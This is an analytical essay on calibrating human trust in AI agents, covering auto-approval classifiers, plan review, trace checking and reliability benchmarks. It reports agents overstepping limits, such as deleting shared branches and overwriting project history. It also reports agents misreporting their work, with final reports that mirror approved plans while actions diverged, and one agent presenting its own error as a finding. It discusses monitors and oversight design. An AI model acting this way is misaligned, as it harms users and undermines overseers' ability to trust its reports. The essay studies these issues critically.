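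The classifier also makes mistakes. In a test Anthropic described, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

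The company concedes in the same article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company's later comparisons involve typical users, so they can't show that a careful user should switch. The programmer and writer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

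Anthropic designed or commissioned the safety comparisons between auto mode and manual approval, and it has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Claude Code. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic says that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). These gains would make auto mode attractive to Anthropic even if it were no safer than manual approval, so outside researchers should repeat the comparisons.

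None of the comparisons measured trust. In auto mode, the user mostly sees the combined results of the agent and the classifier. If the classifier stops the agent from deleting a shared folder and the agent then finds a safer method, she may see only a finished task. Her trust in the combined system could be well calibrated even though she greatly overestimates the agent itself, which would matter once she used the same agent without the classifier.

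### What a rejected plan tells us

Users reject plans far more often than commands, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that they scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but rejecting a plan in Claude Code means choosing to keep planning, often with a request for changes. A programmer might reject a sound plan because it uses an unfamiliar library or because reading it gave her a better idea. She could also reject one plan several times as Claude revises it.

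People who use plan mode have often chosen to plan first, which suggests they want to examine the approach. The 39% may partly reflect who uses plan mode and for which tasks.

Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues cited both errors and preferences as reasons for stepping in while an agent worked. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings and overcomplicated approaches can show up in a plan, so reading the plan gives users a chance to catch the two problems developers cited most.

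The rejection rate doesn't show whether users catch flawed plans. To measure that, independent reviewers would have to rate the plans, as He and colleagues did, and then compare how often users reject good and flawed ones. Suppose half the plans are flawed. Users could reach a rejection rate of 39% by rejecting 68% of the flawed plans and 10% of the good ones, or by rejecting 39% of each. The participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted good and flawed plans about equally. Programmers may do much better because they know more about their own projects and have more to lose, but Anthropic's figures don't establish that they do.

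### How supervision changes with experience

Six months before the change of default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code varied with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

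Anthropic interprets the two trends as users changing strategy as they gain experience, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. If so, experienced users have moved from the "approve" grade of involvement in execution to viewing the work and taking over when necessary. Unlike the plant operators who switched to manual control, they would still see how the agent performs.

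The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely. Someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the next prompt and has little need to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she corrects the agent mainly by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise while total corrections fall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the old default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. The comparison is also between different groups of people, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning.

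Users interrupted the agent mostly for reasons unrelated to danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue by themselves.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users with well-calibrated trust should intervene less as an agent becomes more reliable, but complacent users would also intervene less. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the remaining interventions came in the sessions that were going wrong.

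### The case that agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that inattentive approval results partly from how companies design agents. They argue that supervising an agent gradually weakens the abilities people need to supervise it well.

Their argument begins with the user's workload. She has to pursue her own goal while tracking the agent's plan, judging each action and anticipating its consequences, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it. She therefore relies on shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy or assuming that the agent will follow its plan. She also gets less practice at the work itself, so she becomes less able to recognise a mistake or take over. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this last problem an irony of automation, because automation leaves people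 poorly prepared for the rare cases when they most need to intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues add that tired users' approvals could make the agent itself worse. Companies may train or evaluate agents using signs of user approval. If tired people approve plans that are easy to skim, training could favour confident, oversimplified plans over correct ones, even if nobody intended it. Later users would then find it even harder to tell good plans from bad.

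The evidence for these steps is uneven. Studies of programmers support the claim about shortcuts, and the tester study fits the claim about fatigue. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI, including an essay-writing study that recorded reduced brain connectivity. The training loop is a prediction. A fall in refusals within one session doesn't show lasting damage, because a tired programmer may be alert again the next day. The remedy depends on the cause, since a break can relieve fatigue but only practice can restore a skill.

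Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both. Developers could deliberately slow the user down at important moments, for example by requiring her to record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" To avoid adding to her fatigue, the software could set firm limits on what the agent may do alone, group related changes for review, and automatically check whatever needs no human judgement.

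Organisations that use agents would also have duties. They could enforce breaks, rotate supervisors, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also separate the person who approves an action from anyone who benefits from it, and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. Other proposals involve monitoring supervisors, for example by tracking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much.

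An organisation can monitor a supervisor by planting known errors in the agent's work and seeing whether she catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This would show how well people tell correct work from errors in their own jobs, where real errors may be too rare to measure it. But if planted errors are more common than real ones, and the supervisor judges from them how often the agent fails, she will trust the agent too little. To prevent this, the organisation would need to tell her which errors were planted.

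Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, and that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. They do not test the full set of measures on people supervising agents, so it isn't clear which measures would help or how much friction users would tolerate before switching them off.

### Whether automated checks free attention

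Anthropic's reasoning suggests that if software reviews routine commands, people can save their attention for decisions where they have more to contribute, such as what the agent should build and how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a classifier attributed roughly 70% of planning decisions to the user, but only 20% of execution decisions. Prompts about individual commands therefore interrupt people over decisions they mostly leave to the agent.

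Mitchell and colleagues would accept part of this, since their remedies include automated checks. But they doubt that better tools are enough, because people can still become too tired or out of practice to use them well.

It is also unclear where the freed attention goes. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once and checks on them when he needs to. Because he divides his attention among several agents, he might not give any one plan more of it. Reviewing the output is already a strain, with 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreeing that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

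In Yan's study, one group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could act, had to ask or must never act, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. They also blocked less overreach overall, but felt no less in control.

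Yan cautions that the approval rates are not directly comparable because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw. Setting the rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Anthropic's check, by contrast, can block an action without asking anyone.

Approving a plan doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to every command that carries it out. Anthropic describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of the code. The agent began deleting copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own computer. Someone could think carefully and approve a plan to clean up old branches without agreeing to delete the shared copies.

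To test whether automated checks free people's attention for planning, researchers could plant flaws in some plans and randomly assign programmers to manual approval or auto mode. If the checks do free attention, the auto mode group should reject more of the flawed plans without rejecting more of the sound ones.

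## Checking an agent's record of its steps

A user who lets an agent work alone can check its work afterwards by reading its trace, the displayed record of its reasoning and actions. Traces provide process information and follow Lee and See's advice to reveal a system's intermediate results. They help to calibrate trust only if people can use them to tell good work from bad. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do this in three studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Their redesigned trace made people faster at finding errors and more confident in their verdicts, but hardly more accurate.

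### Errors that users missed

All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. They could edit its plans, take over the browser and retry after a failure. Even so, one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and ten of 12 to price annual passes for an aquarium. Everyone had the same trace, so these figures don't show whether the trace helped.

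Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd, so they could miss a wrong answer that looked normal.

### Four steps in checking one answer

The aquarium task shows how much work a proper check involves. The agent had to calculate how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. In an example with invented prices, the agent finds that day tickets cost $40 per adult and $30 for the older child, the younger child enters free, and passes for the whole family cost $300 in total. Day tickets for four visits would cost $440, so the agent reports a saving of $140.

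The user first has to find out what the agent assumed. Magentic-UI assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. If residents paid $32 and $24, the saving would be only $52.

She then has to compare these assumptions with her request, which doesn't say where the family lives or when it will visit. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. A user who checks the trace only against the words of her request will find no conflict, because she never said which price she meant.

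The third step is to check the sources. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate. Another participant saw that the agent was "not on the official website" and decided to trust it anyway.

Finally, she has to judge how any fault affects the result. None of the three who spotted the estimated price went on to find the correct answer. With the invented prices, if a child's ticket really costs $25, the saving falls from $140 to $120, which probably wouldn't change anyone's mind. The residence error matters more because, at resident prices, a family that made only three of its four visits would lose money on the passes.

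The agent's arithmetic is correct in all these versions. In the third study, participants often checked what was easiest to verify, such as the sums or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge finished work and could also open the full trace.

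| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. But participants' explanations also suggest the flowchart's focus on process was a problem. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, much as participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted plausible plans. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

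Participants also had trouble with the specification, which left out the agent's process. They found it disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than they did with the other summaries.

### More confidence without more errors found

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Users could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

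They judged 73% of answers correctly with the original trace (35 of 48 judgments) and 77% with the new interface (37 of 48). Their average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. The judgment counts are calculated from averages, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report them.

| Agent's answer and user's verdict | Original trace: judgments | Original trace: confidence | New interface: judgments | New interface: confidence |
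|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong, accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Right, accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right, rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose only because they accepted two right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. They did catch errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

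With the original trace, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the new interface, this difference disappeared, because confidence rose most among people who accepted a wrong answer and fell slightly among those who accepted a right one.

The question was about people's confidence in their own verdict. For someone who has accepted an answer, this amounts to trust in that answer, though not in the agent generally. In Lee and See's terms, the resolution of that trust got worse. Higher average confidence could be an improvement if people had been too doubtful before, but greater confidence in a wrong answer is worse however confident they were at first.

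This result is based on only 11 judgments with each interface, and the 95% confidence interval ranges from almost no effect to a very large one. The study was also too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy. Many participants did the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have masked differences between the interfaces.

The ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it was not, so the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. Software that made such a checklist from the trace could do the same.

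### Accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern with answers to exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. They chose questions too hard for most participants to solve, and half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. People who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers but still 54% of the wrong ones.

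Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures for full traces don't quite support this, since the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers grew from 6 percentage points to 21. But the traces did not help people reject errors. People shown arguments both for and against the answer rejected more errors, accepting 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. The gap was again 21 points, so which format is better depends on whether accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. Each group had only 25 people.

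Users' preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning and showed it to 50 people in six formats. In the most popular format, the model set out a plan and then carried it out. People located the planted error 57% of the time in this format, compared with 96% in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also wrongly saw errors in 19% of the sound examples, compared with 8% in the plain format. The arguments were only about four steps long, so the plain format might do worse on an agent's trace of 50 actions.

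### Higher trust in an in-car assistant

Seeing an agent's steps can also raise trust in the agent itself. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car. The 45 participants, all from one car company, asked it to do things such as navigate to a contact whose address was in an email and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version showed that it was planning and then stayed silent until it had the full answer. The other reported its planned steps and results as it worked, about every five seconds.

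People trusted the version with updates more, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. They also thought it was faster and more reliable, although both versions finished at the same moment and followed scripts that led to the same successful result.

Kirmayr and colleagues did not vary the assistant's reliability, and they told participants that the study was about feedback, not the AI's performance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the updates improved calibration. Higher trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the assistant too little. The assistant also made no mistakes that should have lowered their trust.

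A driver can reasonably rely more on the assistant that gives updates. A driver who hears the wrong address can correct it before setting off, so delegating to this version is safer even if it fails just as often. But the chance to correct mistakes isn't evidence that the assistant makes fewer of them.

In interviews, participants wanted less detail once the assistant had shown it was reliable. "With more trust, it can say less," one said. They still wanted to hear more when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. Kirmayr and colleagues recommend starting with detailed updates and reducing them as the assistant proves reliable.

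Reducing updates could go wrong if designers treat the driver's trust as evidence that the assistant is reliable. The updates would raise her trust, the software would respond by sending fewer of them, and she would see less of the assistant's work even though it had not improved. The reduction should depend on a record of the assistant's successes and failures. Her complaints would be a poor source for that record, because she would notice fewer mistakes with fewer updates.

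### Plausible and faithful accounts

A trace is plausible if it looks right to the reader. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. The paper describes a test that changes a step that should affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes as expected. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Most users can't run this test.

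A faithful trace can still describe bad work. If the aquarium agent writes that it couldn't find the child's price and guessed $30, the trace may be faithful, and the user can spot the problem by reading it. But if the agent guessed and writes that it took the price from the aquarium's website, the trace is just as plausible, and she has to visit the site to find the error.

Users who read only the agent's closing summary see much less than the full record shows. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with software logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in 11. A summary is partly meant to leave things out, but the proportion of actions mentioned was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so users can't take a fuller report as a sign of better work.

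The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions moved further from that plan. This is a problem for staged control, because a user who approved the plan may find that the report matches it even though the agent did something else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how often the reports were false, because their automated method for checking claims failed when they compared it with human judgments.

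### Evidence from outside the agent's account

To check the account, the user needs evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a log that software makes of each command or click, or the state of the world afterwards. In the pizza task, one participant read in Magentic-UI's trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two.

The user also needs to know what the agent didn't do. A list of the agent's actions won't mention an official website it never opened. Participants in all three Magentic-UI studies cared about the agent's choice of sources, and some wanted to see the alternatives it had passed over.

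According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred in 72% of failed runs. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence, but a separate checker, human or automated, could have used it. In the other 28% of failed runs, even a checker that missed nothing in the trace would have needed evidence from elsewhere.

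The useful parts are hard to find, though. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents in *HANSEL* and judged that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same search terms and filters. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, the user can see this and correct the search on the page. In a study with 14 people, the tool reduced effort and the time people took on tasks they completed correctly. But it missed about one in seven of the pages that mattered, so a user who sees only its selection could overlook an error.

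Checking only the result can also miss failures. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites research in which up to 27% of agent failures left hidden damage even though the result looked correct. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who checked only the agent's output judged its work correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, and people who checked only its steps did so in 0 of 2. With an interface that displayed the agent's workflow, people who compared the output with the steps judged correctly in 11 of 13 sessions. Participants chose how to check, so those who checked more may simply have been more careful.

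Even a thorough check covers only one run. To decide how far to trust the agent next time, the user also needs to know how often its answers to similar requests have been right.

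## When an agent's reliability differs from task to task

An agent's record on similar requests depends on which requests count as similar. If a user groups tasks the agent does well with tasks it does badly, the average will be inaccurate for both. Even if her trust matches that average exactly, she may still rely on the agent for tasks it does badly.

### Calibrated on average and wrong on each task

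Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of type A tasks, such as booking simple return flights, and on 45% of type B tasks, such as rearranging a trip with four stops. For its user, one failure cancels out the gains from four successes, so she should rely on the agent only where it succeeds more than 80% of the time. She doesn't distinguish between the two types, and her trust equals the agent's overall success rate.

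| | Equal numbers of A and B | Nine A tasks for each B task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's overall success rate, and her trust | 70% | 90% |
| Error in her trust on A | 25 points too low | 5 points too low |
| Error in her trust on B | 25 points too high | 45 points too high |
| What she does | Every task by hand | Leaves every task to the agent |
| Result | Disuse on A | Misuse on B |

In both cases, the errors cancel out over all her tasks, so her trust looks perfectly calibrated. But in the second case, B tasks make up only a tenth of her work and account for more than half of the agent's failures.

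The agent is the same in both cases, but her mix of tasks differs. Once A tasks make up more than 70% of her work, her trust crosses the threshold and she switches from using the agent for nothing to using it for everything.

Leaving every task to the agent can be sensible for someone who can't tell A from B. Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure loses 4, and a task done by hand scores 0. Over 90 A tasks and 10 B tasks, the agent has 90 successes and 10 failures in total, which scores 90 − 40 = 50 points, compared with 0 for doing everything by hand. Leaving it only the A tasks would score 67.5, so the user loses 17.5 points by not being able to tell the two types apart.

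Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because she has a single impression of the whole agent. Poor resolution can cause the same problem. If she knew that B was harder but trusted the agent at 72% on A and 68% on B, she would still do everything by hand.

### Measuring agents over repeated runs

Benchmarks usually report an agent's average success from a single run of each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures what the average success rate leaves out. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them.

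| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Success or failure, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changes that shouldn't matter | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
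| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

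Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It deliberately leaves out how often the agent succeeds, so it differs from capability in Lee and See's sense. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Over 24 months of model releases, the score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. Newer agents therefore fail less often than older ones, but their behaviour is not much more regular.

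The consistency results matter most for calibrating trust by task. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues took the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, and then averaged this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Two agents that are each right 60% of the time can therefore score differently. One that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds on three runs in five of every task scores 0.04. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent but not the second, because 60% is the right level of trust for every task the second agent does.

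Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so a single success is weak evidence that an agent will succeed when the user repeats the request. Recent models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

On GAIA, several models also did markedly worse when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning. A user would see both versions as the same task, so sorting tasks by topic would not help her predict the drop.

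The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and other set-ups could give different results. It also predates the current leading models.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

If a user can't tell which tasks an agent will fail, the agent might be able to warn her. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration measured whether, for example, agents were right 80% of the time when they stated 80% confidence. Discrimination measured whether agents were more confident when they succeeded than when they failed. These measures correspond closely to Lee and See's calibration and resolution, but they describe the agent's confidence in itself rather than a user's trust.

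An agent can be well calibrated and still not discriminate between tasks it is likely to get right and tasks it is likely to get wrong. With equal numbers of A and B tasks, an agent that stated 70% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which results to check. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The agent that always says 70% would score 0.79, and one that says 95% on A and 45% on B would score 0.85.

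Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were the best calibrated. Overconfidence was still severe on τ-bench, however. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse.

Even with the improvement, using most models' confidence to pick out the τ-bench results worth keeping worked no better than chance. It worked modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. On GAIA, most models' confidence helped a little. The τ-bench comparison is imprecise because it uses only 26 tasks.

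The agents also gave their confidence only after finishing the work, when it could help a user decide whether to check the result but was too late to help her decide whether to edit the plan.

### Differences between kinds of work

Newer measurements show that an agent's overall rank can mislead people about its performance on particular kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped this index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering.

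Epoch has also tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the agents did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgment. The two best agents, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average.

Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. A user who took the 65% figure as the chance of getting usable work would therefore trust these agents far too much.

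The average also understates what agents can do across all of Epoch's work. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on average, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index.

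### Why a user's trust may not follow the task

The user in the two-task example could correct her trust by learning that A and B differ, but this is hard if they look alike to her. For example, Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart, but it produced a cluttered one when Epoch gave it examples of the house style and had it design a graphic. Someone who types "make a chart of this" might want either a basic chart or a graphic designed in a house style.

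Functional specificity requires a user to sort tasks by the differences that affect the agent's success, and rough sorting may not be enough. Suppose the agent is more reliable on A tasks than on B tasks, and the user has nine A tasks for each B task and classifies 80% of each type correctly. Out of 100 tasks, she labels 26 as B, but 18 of those are really A. The agent succeeds on almost 80% of the tasks she labels B, so her labels barely help her decide when to rely on it.

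Rare feedback also keeps specificity low. After 20 tasks in the same proportions, she has seen the agent attempt B about twice. There is a one in five chance that both succeeded, in which case her experience gives her no reason to treat B differently.

Late feedback mostly harms temporal specificity. In the simple update rule for the pasteurisation plant, the user saw the controller's performance after every session. A traveller, by contrast, may discover only on arrival that her agent booked the hotel for the wrong month, and by then she may have relied on the agent for dozens of other bookings.

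When she misses an error, she counts the task as a success, which lowers the resolution of her trust. If she notices one failure in five, the agent appears to succeed on 99% of A tasks and 89% of B tasks. The gap appears to be 10 points when it is really 50, and both apparent success rates are above her threshold.

Taking part in the work corrects this only if the errors are visible at the stage where she takes part. In He and colleagues' experiment, people trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones. Other errors are visible in the execution but not in the result. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch and set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up would have seen an interesting result, but inspecting the settings could have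 revealed the mistake.

A cautious user tries an agent on easy tasks first. Lee and See report that trust stays higher when reliability starts high and then declines than when it starts low and rises, so the agent's early successes may keep her trust high when she moves on to harder tasks.

On GAIA, all the models became less accurate as the tasks got harder. A user's trust would need enough functional specificity to vary with a task's difficulty as well as its subject, and her own sense of difficulty is a poor guide. GAIA's designers chose questions that are simple for people, who typically get more than 90% right, but hard for AI systems. The number of actions the agent takes may give her a clue, because Gemini and many Claude models took far more on the harder questions.

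A model update can make a user's experience with an agent out of date, even if it was accurate before. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65%, but Fable 5.2 scored 82%. If Epoch's tasks and grading stayed comparable, the Fable update raised average performance substantially, while the Astra update left it unchanged. A user whose trust had good temporal specificity would adjust it to match each new version, but her own record covers only the old ones.

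An update can raise an agent's average success rate and still make the agent less useful. Suppose success falls from 95% to 78% on type A tasks and rises from 45% to 72% on type B tasks. With equal numbers of each, the average rises from 70% to 75%, but the user should now rely on the agent for neither type.

### When the purpose covers everything

A user with no record of an agent's performance can base her trust on its purpose. This works best for a system with a narrow intended use. Lee and See cite research in which people thought that a television set showing only news had better content than one showing many kinds of programme. They interpret this as trust based on the set's purpose.

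She can learn much less from the purpose of a general-purpose agent. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, do online research, analyse scientific data, create websites, and install and test software. A list like that covers almost anything she might want done on a computer. If both A and B are intended uses, knowing the purpose can't help her judge whether the agent is more reliable at one than the other. She may also infer performance from purpose, assuming that the agent is good at everything on the list.

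OpenAI also reports that the agent scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That score is an average too, so it doesn't show which of the listed uses are likely to go wrong.

An agent that succeeds on 95% of one type of task and 45% of another has no single reliability until someone specifies the mix of tasks. Reliability engineers traditionally do this with an operational profile, which describes the demands a system will meet in use. They need the profile to calculate the probability that the system will run without failure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents have no fixed profile, because they may encounter any website, tool or instruction.

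An agent with a narrow purpose can still be unreliable at some tasks. Air Canada's chatbot was there to answer customers' questions, but it wrongly told one customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and a tribunal ordered it to compensate him. A list of the tasks that an agent often fails would be more useful than a broad description of its purpose, because users could see which uses are less reliable.

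### Adjusting trust to the stakes

Some people seem to adjust their trust to the situation even without such a list. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT and asked how hallucinations (false but plausible statements) had affected their trust. Among the 187 who used such models, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant loss. In open-ended answers, 11% described consciously adapting their trust to the situation, though others may do so without having mentioned it.

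Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust to the context rather than mistrust ChatGPT altogether. But some of the adjustment they describe depends on the stakes rather than on ChatGPT's accuracy. One participant trusted it completely when a mistake would not matter, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". Higher stakes don't make an answer less accurate, although a person may reasonably need more trust before relying on it.

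Caution about important tasks can prevent serious mistakes, but it doesn't help a user tell A from B when both are important. In the example with nine A tasks for each B, her trust is 90%. If she raised her threshold from 80% to 92%, she would stop misusing the agent on B, but she would also stop using it on A, where it succeeds 95% of the time.

Another participant came closer to functional specificity, relying on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but never for important and complex questions, especially in unfamiliar fields. This may be a good distinction, since complexity could well affect accuracy.

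Other people generalised from a single error. After seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, one respondent wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The survey itself therefore caused part of the reported loss of trust.

All of this evidence is self-reported. Ryser and colleagues did not observe what people did with ChatGPT's answers or check how accurate those answers were, so the survey can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

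### Telling users where reliability drops

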